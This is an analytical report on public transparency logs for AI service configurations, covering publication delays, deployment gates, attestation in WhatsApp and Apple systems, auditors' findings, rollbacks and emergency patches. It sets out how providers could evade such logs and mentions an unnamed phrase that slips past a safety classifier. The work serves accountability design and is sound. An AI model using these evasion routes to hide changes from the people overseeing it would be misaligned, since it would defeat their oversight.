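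Routing can create a similar problem for individual users. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a subscriber to OpenAI's coding tool describes noticing on February 12 that it had suddenly slowed down. The subscriber turned on the tool's logs and found that the older GPT-5.2 had answered. A post in the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quotes the company's plan to notify users whom its cybersecurity checks had rerouted.

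If the routing rule had been in force for weeks, even a log entry published the moment it took effect would not have told this subscriber that the rule applied to them that afternoon. For that, they needed something like Schmalbach's route receipt. But if OpenAI had just changed a threshold, a log entry published promptly could have explained the difference. Such changes seem likely, because OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes the safeguards on its newer cybersecurity models as "still being calibrated".

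A fast log can also help people rule out a declared change when there hasn't been one. With a one-minute delay, a user who sees no new entry knows that the provider had declared nothing up to a minute ago and can look for another explanation. With a one-day delay, any change from the last 24 hours could still be the cause.

### Is a day soon enough?

A day's delay is usually short enough for working out afterwards what happened. A researcher or regulator who asks in June what a chatbot was doing in March loses nothing if the entries appeared a day late. Chan's suggestions for reporting how well models follow their published rules include regular reports and collections of past incidents, which also work with a day's delay, although he lists real-time dashboards as another option. Camargo argues that answers alone can't identify the component responsible for a bias. This is still true months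 later, and a log entry that appeared late can still supply the missing information.

Most of the companies in these cases took longer than a day to explain what had happened. Log entries with a one-day delay would have appeared up to 18 hours before xAI's explanation in May and about three days before its explanation in July. An entry for the change that contained Claude Code's memory bug would have appeared almost four weeks before Anthropic's account.

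But a one-day allowance gives a provider time to see how a change turns out before describing it. An engineer who logs a prompt edit within a minute has to state its purpose without knowing how users will react. After a night of complaints, the same engineer might be tempted to call the edit a minor technical adjustment, or to leave it out of the log. It would be better to submit the entry immediately to a log that publishes a day later, because the provider would have to describe the change before seeing the results.

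The benefit of faster publication depends on how quickly people respond. In the 2023 Let's Encrypt case, the authority decided to stop issuing certificates 27 minutes after a monitor's first alert. An AI provider that served 1,000 responses a second and halted a bad change 27 minutes after its entry appeared would send 1.62 million responses in that time.

| Delay before the entry | Time until the provider halts the change | Responses in that time |
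|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 24 hours 27 minutes | 88.0 million |
| 1 minute | 28 minutes | 1.68 million |
| 1 second | 27 minutes 1 second | 1.62 million |

Shortening the logging delay from a day to a minute would prevent 98% of the responses users receive from unlogged behaviour, while shortening it further to a second would prevent only 3.5% of those that remained.

A 27-minute response is probably optimistic for an AI service. Software can detect a faulty certificate automatically, whereas OpenAI took two days to decide that its own model was behaving badly. If the response took two days, publishing after a minute instead of a day would shorten the total from three days to about two, a much smaller proportional reduction than with a 27-minute response.

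Some users can act without waiting for the provider. Chan gives the example of parents who switch to another model, or add safeguards, because they don't like how the current one is meant to treat children. They can do this only after they learn about a change, so a one-day delay means their child spends another day using a service they might have rejected.

A one-day logging delay would therefore have been short enough for most of the Claude Code problems, but it would not have helped users during either Grok incident. A one-minute delay could have helped in both Grok incidents if somebody was reading the log and the entries included the text. A few seconds more or less does not seem to have mattered to any of the outcomes.

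We know about these examples only because somebody noticed the behaviour, so they are a biased sample. A service that started to favour one brand might continue for months without anyone complaining. The log entry could then be the first warning anyone outside received, and publishing it a day late would be far better than never publishing it.

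## Can a change be logged before any user meets it?

Yes, a log can publish an entry within seconds, so a provider can wait for publication before serving a change to any user, which reduces the exposure window to zero. Meta does something close to this for some of the AI features in WhatsApp. It records system prompts, models and safety thresholds in a log that another company runs, and users' phones won't send messages to servers whose software isn't in it. But publishing first ensures only that a configuration is public before its first use. The provider can still switch between configurations it has already published, and the log won't show the switch.

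### A gate in the deployment system

The rule works as a gate between building a configuration and running it. For the 10:00 prompt edit, the steps would go roughly like this:

1. The provider builds the complete bundle, with the exact version of every component, and computes its digest.
2. It submits an entry with the digest, and with the text of the prompt if that is public.
3. It waits for a published checkpoint that covers the entry and has enough witness signatures.
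4. It saves the inclusion proof next to the bundle.
5. Each server recomputes the digest before loading the bundle and checks it against the proof. If the check fails, the server keeps the old bundle.
6. The pilot group gets the new prompt.

The longest wait calculated earlier for a log with witnesses was 15.5 seconds, so if a reviewer approved the edit at 10:02 and the provider submitted it at 10:03, the prompt could still go live at 10:05 as planned.

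If a provider runs the check only once, in its release pipeline, anyone with access to the servers could bypass it by copying a prompt straight onto them, much as somebody got around xAI's review process in May 2025. Checking on every server makes this harder, though an engineer who controls the servers can probably turn off the check.

A change can also pass the gate before anyone has read its entry. Suppose a provider publishes the entry for a bad prompt, makes the prompt live one minute later, and halts it 27 minutes after publication, which is how long Let's Encrypt took to stop after the first alert in 2023. At 1,000 responses a second, the service sends 1.56 million responses under that prompt, even though the exposure window is zero. Holding the prompt for half an hour after publication would have prevented all of them. Half an hour is a long time to hold every change, but it might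 be tolerable for routine prompt edits.

### Who enforces the rule?

A gate inside the provider's own systems can block a change that an engineer forgot to log, but users still have to trust the company not to bypass it. To prevent a deliberate bypass, the check has to run outside those systems, such as on the user's device.

The device can use remote attestation, which relies on a secret key that the manufacturer built into the server's processor. When the server starts, the processor hashes the software it is loading (the hash is called a measurement) and later signs a report containing the measurement. The device checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and looks for evidence that the measurement is in the log. If it finds none, it sends nothing. The software runs in a trusted execution environment, which keeps its memory encrypted so that the people operating the machine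 can't read or alter it.

| What goes wrong | Gate in the provider's systems | Gate on the user's device |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer forgets to log a prompt | The servers don't load it | The device refuses to connect |
| Somebody turns off the check on the servers | The prompt goes live unlogged | The device refuses to connect |
| The provider decides to skip the log | The prompt goes live unlogged | The device refuses to connect |
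| The provider removes the check from its app | No effect | The prompt goes live unlogged |

(The right-hand column assumes that the attestation covers the prompt, which it may not.)

The last row describes the main weakness. In Certificate Transparency, one company issues the certificate and another makes the browser that checks it, whereas Meta writes both WhatsApp and the software on its servers. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025), an audit by the security company NCC Group, points out that WhatsApp's source code is not public, so an outsider would have to take the finished app apart to confirm what it checks. Still, a company that removed the check would have to ship the altered app to people's phones, where researchers could find it.

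A chatbot on a website would be harder to protect. The provider sends the page's code again on each visit, so it could leave out the check for a single visitor. Business customers are in a better position because they could run their own checking software before sending requests to a provider's developer interface.

### How WhatsApp's servers get their prompts

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta can't read them, which makes it hard for an AI model on Meta's servers to summarise a group chat for a user. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper last updated in October 2026, describes Meta's solution, a system called Private Processing that runs the model in trusted execution environments. The system is meant to protect privacy rather than provide accountability for prompts, but it still needs to check changes before they reach users. In April 2025, Meta required that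 any attempt to weaken the protection either make the system stop or become publicly discoverable.

When Meta pushes a new component to production, it first archives a copy for researchers. It then submits the component's digest to a log run by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Cloudflare adds the digest and returns a signature, which Meta stores with the component. When somebody asks for a summary, the phone and the server go through these steps before the phone sends any messages:

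1. The phone sends a random number, so that the server can't answer with an old report.
2. The server's AMD processor signs a report covering the measurement of its software, the random number and a fresh encryption key.
3. The server adds Cloudflare's signatures for its software, its prompts and the other components it has loaded.
4. The phone checks all the signatures, and checks that no component has expired or appears on a list of withdrawn ones.
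5. The phone encrypts the messages with a key that only this server can use.

The server that talks to the phone then makes the same kind of check on the servers that run the language model.

The log covers more of the configuration than its privacy purpose might suggest. Meta gives each kind of component its own section of the log, called a namespace, with entries for prompts, language model versions, programs, "thresholds for integrity checks" and even a list of trending topics. Meta generally uses "integrity" for content safety, so the integrity thresholds are probably the nearest thing to a classifier threshold.

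The entries for prompts and models are hash-only. Meta keeps the contents private, and Bakos Lang and colleagues report that outside reviewers can see them only under a confidentiality agreement. A monitor can tell that a prompt has changed and when Cloudflare signed the new digest, but not whether Meta fixed a typo or told the model to leave criticism of Meta out of its summaries. If xAI had used entries like these in May 2025, a monitor would have known before dawn that Grok had a new prompt, but would have had no reason to be alarmed by it.

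Cloudflare's log also lacks the hash tree that a transparency log usually has, as Meta's white paper acknowledges in a footnote. The phone therefore can't recompute a root and gets only Cloudflare's signed statement that it has added the digest. This is better than an old certificate log's promise to add an entry later, but the phone still has to trust Cloudflare. Bakos Lang and colleagues called the term "inclusion proof" slightly misleading for this arrangement.

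### What the auditors found in the gate

Meta hired two companies to examine the system before its launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a report by the security company Trail of Bits, describes 28 problems, six of which directly concern whether the log is complete and up to date.

| Problem | What it allowed | Severity | Outcome |
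|---|---|---|---|
| Attestations had no freshness check | Somebody who broke into one server could reuse its report indefinitely | High | Fixed |
| Phones did not check namespaces | A server could run software listed only in a test log | High | Fixed |
| Logged components never expired | Old software with known flaws could come back | Informational | Fixed |
| The check on prompts and models could fail silently | A server could start with an unlogged prompt | Low | Fixed |
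| Digests left out file names | Somebody could rearrange logged files | Low | Not fixed |
| Log entries were not linked to earlier ones | Cloudflare and Meta together could rewrite history | Informational | Not fixed |

The silent failure shows how easily a gate can fail. Meta had written a program to check the prompts and models and had configured the server to run it before the main service, but the setting controlled only the order in which the two programs started. A second setting should have made the main service depend on the check, but the tool that built the system image ignored it. When the auditors altered a component so that it no longer matched its logged digest, the check printed an error and failed, but the service started normally. After the fix, the service did not start when the check failed. An AI provider could find such mistakes by regularly trying to deploy an unlogged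 prompt and confirming that the service does not start.

The problem with namespaces was more serious. Cloudflare kept several logs for Meta, including test logs, and phones accepted a signature from any of them. A dishonest engineer could have put a malicious system image in a test log that nobody watched, and phones would have treated it as published. Phones now accept signatures only from namespaces on a trusted list.

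Hess and colleagues illustrate the problem with file names using two prompts, one for long conversations and one for short ones. The system hashed the contents of each file, sorted the hashes alphabetically by file name, and hashed the result, but it did not include the names themselves. An engineer could rename the long prompt to something the program ignores and give its old name to the short prompt. If the files stayed in the same order, the digest would not change, even though the server would now use the short prompt for long conversations.

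The auditors' summary lists this problem as resolved, but their detailed review lists it as unresolved. Meta left it unfixed because, it said, these files can't contain any code that the server would run. That addresses the worst attack the auditors had in mind, in which a rearranged file lets an attacker take over the server. Prompts could still be swapped, which would matter a good deal in a log meant to record them. An AI provider can avoid the problem by hashing a single package that includes the file names.

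The last row of the table follows from the missing hash tree. Cloudflare could show a monitor one digest on Tuesday and show someone else a different digest for the same entry on Friday. The two readers would have to compare every entry to find the discrepancy. Hess and colleagues suggested including each digest in the next one, and eventually moving to a Merkle tree. Meta answered that cheating would require two companies and that future versions would rely less on trust, but the October 2026 white paper still describes a simple log.

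Some of the worst problems involved data that the measurement left out. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* describes a settings file that the server read after the processor had measured the server's software. An engineer could have used a setting in this file to load malicious code without invalidating the attestation. Meta now accepts only certain settings from the file and limits what they can contain.

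Bakos Lang and colleagues explain that Meta didn't add such settings to the attestation because they include internal network addresses that may change quickly. Instead, Meta allows a fixed list of names, with values of at most 50 characters drawn from letters, digits and a few harmless symbols. This is a sensible way to keep out malicious code, but it would be a poor way to control an AI service's behaviour. A provider that supplied a classifier threshold this way could change it from 0.72 to 0.95 without a new measurement or log entry. Engineers will most want to keep frequently changed settings outside the gate, so those settings most need the logged limits described earlier.

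Of the 28 problems Trail of Bits found, it counts 16 as fully fixed before launch, four as partly fixed and eight as unfixed. The unfixed problems are all of low or informational severity. One of the partly fixed problems is that outsiders can't rebuild the system images from public source code. They can inspect a published image, but a small backdoor is much harder to spot in a compiled program than in readable code.

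### Apple's and Google's logs of server software

Apple had built a gate of this kind the year before. *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) describes servers that handle requests too demanding for a phone. An Apple device sends data only to servers that can attest to running publicly listed software. The list is an append-only log, which Willison (2024) called one of the most impressive parts of the design. According to SecurityWeek, Apple has also released the source code of Thimble, the component that enforces the rule on devices.

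Apple publishes its software images within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if the related updates are already available. Until then, the entry in effect gives outsiders only a hash. The exposure window is zero because Apple logs each release before users meet it, but a release that Apple replaces after a month could be out of use before anyone outside the company has examined it. Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta also commit to a maximum delay between logging an image and releasing it.

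Apple's rule clearly covers the programs on its servers, but whether it covers prompts, thresholds and models depends on how Apple delivers them. If a prompt is part of a software image, changing it changes the measurement and requires a new entry. But the contents list of Apple's security guide, as captured by ConductAtlas, includes an appendix on services whose configuration can be updated at runtime, so some settings can evidently change without a new image. A prompt or threshold updated at runtime could change without a new entry unless Apple logged it separately.

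In 2026 Apple extended the system to computers in Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that devices will still trust only software that Apple has approved, and that Apple will publish all the binaries. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google hardware in use. The full protections were due to be phased in during a summer preview period. This example is most useful to AI providers for its scale. Apple is using attested servers for its most demanding tasks, including complex reasoning and models that operate tools. WhatsApp's summaries, when NCC Group audited them, came from Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model that fits on one graphics chip.

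Google's Private AI Compute also has a public log for its server software. Here too, an entry for a program covers a prompt only if the prompt is built into the program or has its own entry.

### Certificates that carry their own proof

Website certificates are moving in a similar direction. Engineers at Google, Cloudflare and elsewhere have been developing a format called Merkle Tree Certificates, mainly because signatures that can resist quantum computers are large and today's certificates need several of them. With this format, a certificate authority first adds an entry to a log and then builds the certificate around a proof that the entry is in the log, so the certificate can't exist until the entry has been logged.

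In the four-entry log from earlier, the third entry's proof was the numbers 33 and 65. If that entry were for a website, its certificate would contain both numbers, and a browser could use them to compute the root, 97. A browser that had already received the root in an update would need nothing more. Other browsers would also need signatures on the root from the authority and from independent parties.

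An AI service could do the same by attaching an inclusion proof for its configuration to each new connection. WhatsApp's servers already attach Cloudflare's signatures, so the main additions would be a real Merkle tree and some witnesses. The device would also need attestation to know that the server is running the configuration described in the proof. Certificates don't need this step because their content is fixed, such as the link between a key and a website, and the browser can see all of it.

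### Bringing back an old configuration

An inclusion proof remains valid indefinitely because the log never deletes the entry. If a new prompt causes problems, the provider can therefore return to the previous one immediately without logging anything, but readers of the log won't know it has done so.

Suppose a provider logs prompt 14 on June 1 and prompt 15 on June 8, and puts each into service the same day. On June 12, after complaints, it goes back to prompt 14. Both entries are still correct, and every device accepts prompt 14, but a reader who looks at the newest entry will think prompt 15 is live. Anyone who tests the service after the switch back and attributes the results to prompt 15 will be wrong.

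Expiry dates limit how long a provider can return to an old version without a new log entry. Bakos Lang and colleagues initially found that WhatsApp would accept an old system image indefinitely. By April 10, 2025, Meta had set a 90-day limit for every type of component, and Hess and colleagues report that it later shortened the limit for system images to three weeks. The provider in the example could return to prompt 14 without a new entry until August 30 under the 90-day limit, or until June 22 under the three-week limit. Hess and colleagues suggested that Meta might eventually make signatures valid for only 24 hours and republish every current component daily. The provider would then need a new entry to return to prompt 14 on June 12 if it had stopped renewing that prompt on June 8.

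Expiry also depends on a clock that nobody can tamper with. A server's operator can normally set its clock, and could set it back to keep an expired component working. Meta's servers therefore compare their own time with the time on the user's phone and use whichever is later.

Meta can also withdraw a component early by adding it to a revocation list, which it publishes every three hours. But each list's signature is valid for 24 hours, so a dishonest server could keep presenting the last list published before the withdrawal for up to a day. The list protects users from an outsider or a rogue engineer who wants to revive an old configuration, but not from Meta itself, which decides what goes on the list.

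### Logging twenty prompts and choosing later

A provider can also log configurations that it hasn't used yet. It may have innocent reasons, such as comparing two prompts in an experiment or preparing a cautious version for an election. But a provider that logs 20 prompts on Monday can switch among them all week without a new entry, and readers will know only that the live prompt is probably one of the 20. If the entries contain just digests, readers also can't tell whether the prompts differ in any important way.

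When a provider logs each component separately, the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of entries. A provider that logs three system images, four prompts, five sets of thresholds and two models makes 14 entries, which it can combine in 3 × 4 × 5 × 2 = 120 ways. Meta's namespaces seem to allow this, because the phone checks that each component is logged and current, but not that Meta declared the combination. Separate entries let Meta update one component without rebuilding the rest. A provider could keep that benefit and declare every combination it uses by also adding the bundle entries described earlier.

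A logged program can also make choices that the log doesn't show. If it contains two sets of instructions and a rule for picking one, its digest stays the same whichever it picks. This is harmless if readers have the code and the rule depends only on what the user asks, but it is a problem if the rule depends on a feature flag that the provider can change from outside.

Pre-logged variants would be most worrying if a provider could choose who gets each one. The provider of an ordinary chatbot usually knows whose account is making a request, so it could give one journalist a special prompt and still pass every check. Private Processing makes this difficult. While WhatsApp is choosing a server, requests use anonymous credentials and travel through a relay run by another company, Fastly, so Meta can't easily direct a particular person to a particular server. This arrangement would be hard to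 copy in full for an AI service that draws on users' past conversations.

### What the gate depends on

If changes must be logged before they are served, a log failure stops new configurations from going live. The old configuration keeps running, so delaying a routine wording change does little harm. A check on the user's device can add another dependency. WhatsApp requires phones to have a current revocation list, so if Cloudflare stopped signing new ones, phones would start rejecting connections within about a day, even if nothing on Meta's servers had changed.

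The gate also makes small changes more cumbersome. Private Processing loads its application software once, when a virtual machine starts. To change that software, Meta starts new machines, moves traffic to them and shuts down the old ones. This prevents anyone from swapping the program after the processor has measured it, and it suits weekly releases. It would work much less well for the earlier example of eight thresholds that each adjust every hour, because the provider would have to log and load 192 new values a day. Logging a rule for each threshold would avoid this, provided the program enforcing the rule is part of the measured software.

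### What would an activation entry add?

The gate shows that a configuration was public before anyone used it. It doesn't show when the provider started using it, when it stopped, or what ran in between. An activation entry would fill this gap by naming the bundle going live, the bundle it replaces, the time, and the product and share of users affected. Here is the example of prompts 14 and 15 again, with a small trial added at the end.

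| Date | What the provider does | Configuration entries only | With activation entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1 | Starts using prompt 14 | Prompt 14 exists | Prompt 14 is live |
| June 8 | Replaces it with prompt 15 | Prompt 15 exists | Prompt 15 has replaced 14 |
| June 12 | Goes back to prompt 14 | No entry | Prompt 14 has replaced 15 |
| June 15 | Tries prompt 15 on 10% of users | No entry | Prompt 15 is live for 10% |

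Activation entries can follow the same rule as the rest of the log. The provider would publish "prompt 14 replaces prompt 15 from 10:05" at 10:04 and then make the switch. The servers would have to check the activation entry as well as the configuration's own proof, so going back to an old prompt would take a few seconds longer than it does without a gate.

A user's device could enforce this too, by accepting a server only if a recent activation entry named the server's bundle. The entry would have to be recent because a dishonest server could otherwise present the June 8 entry for ever. If activation entries lasted an hour, a switch back to prompt 14 could stay hidden for at most an hour. If the provider renewed them automatically each hour, a company with 50 products and one live bundle for each would add 1,200 entries a day. Software could filter out the renewals, and people would need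 to read only the entries that recorded a change. Meta's release procedure creates an entry when Meta releases a component, and afterwards relies on expiry and revocation rather than activation entries.

WhatsApp gives its users some evidence of when software is activated. They can turn on reports, which are off by default, that record the time of each request, the attestation, and when Cloudflare signed the software involved. Suppose Cloudflare signed a component at 10:04 on Monday, and the earliest report from any user that includes it is from 16:30 on Tuesday. The component must have gone live during those roughly 30 hours. More reports would narrow the range, but enough users would have to turn them on and be willing to share them, even though the reports can contain the messages they asked WhatsApp to summarise.

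## What should happen when a patch cannot wait?

An emergency patch can nearly always wait for its log entry, because an entry can be published in seconds and even a hurried deployment usually takes minutes. Waiting is more likely to be a problem when the log is down, or when the entry would reveal a weakness that attackers can still use. During an outage, the provider can use a second log, return to a configuration that is already public, or deploy the patch first and log it late under strict limits. If the patch is sensitive, the provider can publish a digest immediately and the content by a fixed date.

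### When would a few seconds matter?

The log with witnesses in the earlier estimate took 5.7 seconds on average to publish an entry, and 15.5 seconds at most. A provider can often keep this from delaying the patch by submitting the entry while it runs its last tests or copies the patch to its servers. People usually take much longer than the log, as with the 27 minutes at Let's Encrypt and the 16 hours at xAI.

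Some deployment systems are so fast that the delay is noticeable. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan the company wrote after two serious outages, describes a system that delivers a new setting to 90% of its servers within seconds. If an AI provider had such a system and served 1,000 responses a second, waiting 15.5 seconds would produce 15,500 more responses under the faulty configuration.

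Whether the wait matters depends on the fault. If one response in a million is dangerous, the wait adds about 0.016 expected dangerous responses. But if the service is showing 1% of users part of somebody else's conversation, the wait exposes another 155 conversations. In that case the provider should act at once, though it doesn't need to deploy anything unlogged. Months in advance, it could log a configuration with the affected feature turned off, then switch to it when something goes wrong.

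### Fast changes that caused outages

In several well-documented cases, deploying changes quickly caused the damage. Cloudflare uses a machine learning classifier to estimate whether each request to a website comes from a bot. Because bots change tactics quickly, Cloudflare regenerates the classifier's configuration file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network. On November 18, 2025, a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate rows. The file normally listed about 60 features, and the software that read it could handle no more than 200.

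The oversized file crashed Cloudflare's newer traffic software. The older software kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots blocked many people too. For a while, good and bad files alternated, and Cloudflare (2025) reports that its engineers at first suspected an attack. The engineers then restored an earlier version of the file, and most traffic recovered at 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the first errors.

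The outage on December 5 began while engineers were protecting customers from a critical flaw in React, a popular framework for building websites, by gradually increasing the amount of each request that Cloudflare could inspect. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the new size, so they turned it off with a kill switch, using the system that updates every server within seconds. Nobody had used the kill switch on the type of rule involved before, and it triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. According to Cloudflare (2025), the outage lasted 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the web traffic it served.

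Turning off the testing tool broke the network, but it wasn't urgent. The tool had no effect on customers, so the engineers could have turned it off gradually, the way they were rolling out the protective change. An AI provider could make the same mistake by treating every change made during an emergency as urgent. Each change that skips the normal procedure should need its own justification.

CrowdStrike's failure in July 2024 was harder to reverse. The security company sent a faulty file of detection settings to Windows computers around the world and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then, and many needed repair by hand because they could not restart normally.

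### Would a short pause have helped?

A pause between publishing a log entry and activating the change would probably not have prevented any of these failures. The faults appeared only when software used the new settings, so the pause would have delayed them by ten minutes unless somebody had used the time to test. A pause after giving the change to a small group would have helped much more.

On December 5, Cloudflare's automated alerts came three minutes after the change. If the company had updated 1% of its servers and waited five minutes before updating the rest, the errors would have affected about 0.28% of traffic instead of 28%. The alerts would probably have stopped the rollout, though a smaller failure might have taken longer to notice. In November, each new file would have needed its own trial, because a bad file could follow a good one. A five-minute trial would have delayed each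 file by five minutes for most of the network.

Cloudflare concluded that near-instant deployment is "rarely necessary". In a 2026 follow-up, it said it now releases most internal configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically if its measurements worsen. If its software can't read a new configuration, it keeps using the last one that worked. These procedures also carry risks. An outage on February 20, 2026, came from a change that Cloudflare (2026) had made under the same safety programme to replace a manual process with an automated one.

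For an AI service, publishing the log entry before a five-minute trial would add at most 15.5 seconds, or about 5% of the trial's length. The trial would be good at catching crashes but much worse at catching changes in tone. For example, five minutes of error rates would not have revealed that GPT-4o had become too flattering.

### How often would the log be down?

Chrome's 99% availability rule for certificate logs is a reasonable starting point. In *New availability requirements for logs trusted by Chrome*, Ibarra Lopez (2023) announced that from March 31, 2024, the rule would apply separately to nearly every endpoint (an address for one kind of request, such as submitting a certificate). The submission endpoint may therefore be down for up to 21.6 of the 2,160 hours in 90 days.

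If two logs fail independently and each is down 1% of the time, the chance that both are down at once is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. That is about 13 minutes over 90 days. But the benefit depends on how many logs must accept each entry.

| Rule for a valid entry | Time in 90 days when a provider could not log a change |
|---|---|
| One log, with no alternative | 21.6 hours |
| Either of two logs | 13 minutes |
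| Both of two logs | 43 hours |
| Any two of three logs | 39 minutes |

Requiring both logs doubles the downtime because a failure of either one blocks the entry. Requiring any two of three logs still gives every entry an independent second copy and cuts the downtime to 39 minutes.

A provider that issues one emergency patch a month would find its log down about once in eight years if it used a single log, and would find both down once in more than 800 years if it could use either of two. These figures are too optimistic because emergencies and log outages can have the same cause. If a tenth of each log's downtime came from a shared cloud service, both logs would be down together for about 2.3 hours in 90 days, more than ten times as long as if the logs failed independently. A provider whose chatbot and two logs all depended on Cloudflare's network could have lost all three on November 18.

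An average also doesn't show how long each outage lasts. Over 90 days, a log that fails for 14.4 minutes every day and a log that fails once for 21.6 hours both reach 99% availability, but the long outage is much worse for an emergency patch. Cloudflare's certificate logs had a long outage in November 2023, when their data centre lost power completely. *Additional log compliance monitoring data available* (DeBlasio, 2026) announced separate 24-hour figures because users of Chrome's availability data found it hard to judge recent performance from 90-day averages. An agreement between an AI provider and a log operator should probably limit the length of the longest outage as well as average downtime.

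Operators can avoid some outages by running two copies of the log's server. Boneff and Ng describe this as a reliability feature of Tessera, which stops the two copies from updating the tree at once. If too many entries are waiting, the software rejects new ones and can specify when to retry. A deployment tool should retry automatically at that time before anyone declares an emergency.

### Refuse, log later or go back

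If no log is available, the provider has three main choices.

| Choice | When it works best | How somebody could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to deploy | Routine changes | An attacker floods the log to block a security fix |
| Deploy now and log later | New fixes for serious, continuing harm | The provider invents an emergency, or never submits the entry |
| Return to a logged configuration | Faults that a recent change introduced | The provider brings back a version with a known weakness |

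When the log is unavailable, the provider should by default refuse to deploy changes until they can be logged. This is the simplest rule, and a change such as a new tone of voice for a chatbot can wait a day. But refusing is dangerous when the live configuration is causing harm. A provider that doesn't want to make an expensive fix could also blame the log for the delay. A second log makes that excuse less plausible and makes an attack on the first log less likely to block a fix.

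Returning to a logged configuration is often the fastest repair. Cloudflare ended its November outage this way, and OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o by restoring the previous model. Rolling back doesn't fix a newly discovered weakness that has existed for years, because the old versions have it too. For that case, a provider could log restricted configurations in advance, such as one with a stricter classifier or without access to tools, but it would have to test them regularly. Cloudflare's kill switch had worked in earlier incidents, but it failed on a kind of rule it had never been used on.

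Returning to an earlier configuration can also hide a change. Readers need an activation entry to know which configuration is live, as the example of prompts 14 and 15 showed, and an outage delays that entry too. During an outage, servers could accept only the previous bundle and a short list of named fallbacks without a new activation entry. This would prevent a provider from using the outage to bring back whichever logged prompt it chose.

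For a genuinely new fix, the provider could deploy with a signed local record:

1. Two authorised people sign a permit that names the bundle, the reason and an expiry time.
2. The deployment system writes the permit and the bundle's digest to durable storage, which took milliseconds in Beshane's experiment.
3. The servers accept the permit instead of an inclusion proof and load the bundle.
4. When a log is available again, the deployment system submits the record, marked as late.
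5. The servers replace the permit with the inclusion proof.

The main risk is that the provider controls the record until a log accepts it. If the patch turns out badly, somebody could delete the record or rewrite the stated reason. Sending the record's digest to an auditor or regulator before the patch goes live would make this harder, and an email might be enough. A provider that runs its own log could switch it off to create an excuse for logging a patch late, so at least one log needs an independent operator.

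Checks on users' devices complicate this choice. If WhatsApp accepted emergency permits that only Meta had signed, Meta could use one to avoid the log at any time. A device could instead accept only permits that an outside organisation had also signed, or it could refuse all permits and allow only logged fallbacks.

The emergency procedure must also work when other systems have failed. In both of Cloudflare's 2025 outages, its security systems kept employees from reaching tools they needed for the repair. Cloudflare has since built backup ways to get emergency ("break glass") access to 18 important services, and more than 200 employees practised using them in April 2026. An AI provider could similarly rehearse deploying a patch while the log is disconnected and adding the log entry afterwards.

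### Limits on late entries

The provider should have to submit the record within 24 hours of activating the patch or within a few minutes of the log coming back online, whichever comes first. A log that used all the downtime Chrome allows in one outage would be back after 21.6 hours, so 24 hours would cover almost any outage within that limit. The second deadline is needed because 24 hours is far too long when the log is down for only ten minutes.

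The servers can enforce the deadline themselves. If a permit expires before an inclusion proof arrives, they could return to the last logged configuration, or switch to a restricted one if the last logged configuration was the dangerous one. An engineer could extend the permit, but the extension would count as another use of the exception.

Reason codes make emergencies easier to compare. A short list might contain "log unavailable", "attack in progress" and "continuing harm to users". Outsiders can check the first if an independent party measures the log's availability, as Chrome does for certificate logs. According to Acer, Chrome also expects log operators to report incidents and communicate about maintenance and downtime. A provider that repeatedly declared emergencies during the log's planned maintenance would look careless or dishonest. The code should describe the particular change.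 Cloudflare's engineers, for example, could not have used "attack in progress" when they turned off a testing tool.

Counting how often a provider uses the exception shows whether it has become a habit. Suppose a provider makes one emergency patch a week, or 13 in 90 days, and uses a single log with 99% availability. It should need the exception about 0.13 times in that period. If outages were independent from one patch to the next, the chance of needing it twice or more would be about 0.7%. Two uses in separate weeks would therefore deserve an explanation, though two in one day might be innocent, since a single long outage could easily affect several patches.

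A fixed limit on the use of emergency permits would be risky, because the provider might reach it just before people urgently need a patch. It would be safer to require an outside review after a second or third use. The provider could still act, but would have to show the reviewer the permits, the patches and the evidence of an emergency.

### Hiding a weakness until the fix is everywhere

Even when a log works as intended, an entry can help attackers if it reveals too much. Suppose a provider learns that an odd phrase gets dangerous instructions past its safety classifier and adds the phrase to the prompt as something to refuse. Publishing the new prompt immediately would give the phrase to attackers, who could use it on servers that don't have the patch yet or on another company's model.

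A hash-only entry with a disclosure date reduces this problem. The provider publishes an entry that names the product and component and includes a digest of the change, a reason code and the date by which it must reveal the text. On that date it publishes the text, which anyone can check against the digest.

A plain digest does not hide short or predictable content. A classifier threshold between 0.00 and 1.00 with two decimal places has only 101 possible values, so a reader can hash them all almost instantly and see which one matches. If the secret is a two-word phrase in a prompt the reader otherwise knows, and each word comes from a list of 100,000, there are 10 billion possibilities. A computer that tests 10 million a second would try them all in under 17 minutes.

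The provider can prevent such guessing by adding a salt, a random string that it hashes together with the content. With a salt of 32 random bytes, a reader would have to guess both the threshold and one of 2^256 possible salts. The provider keeps the salt secret until the disclosure date, then publishes it with the text. It needs a new salt for every entry. If it reused one, equal thresholds would produce equal digests, and revealing the salt for one entry would make the others easy to guess. A provider that loses a salt can no longer prove what it logged, so the rules should treat a lost salt as a failure to disclose.

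Software companies and security researchers handle the same tension through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately, gives the company time to fix it and publishes the details later. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days for a fix, then waits another 30 days so that people can install it. If attackers are already using the flaw, it allows seven days for the fix. In 2025 it began announcing, within about a week of each report, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire. That announcement resembles a hash-only entry, since the public learns that something exists and when to expect the details.

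The researcher, as an outsider, can publish if the company stalls, but when an AI provider hides its own patch, nobody else has the text. The provider could give the text and salt to an independent auditor on the first day, with permission to publish them if the deadline passes. The auditor could also check that the patch was really about security.

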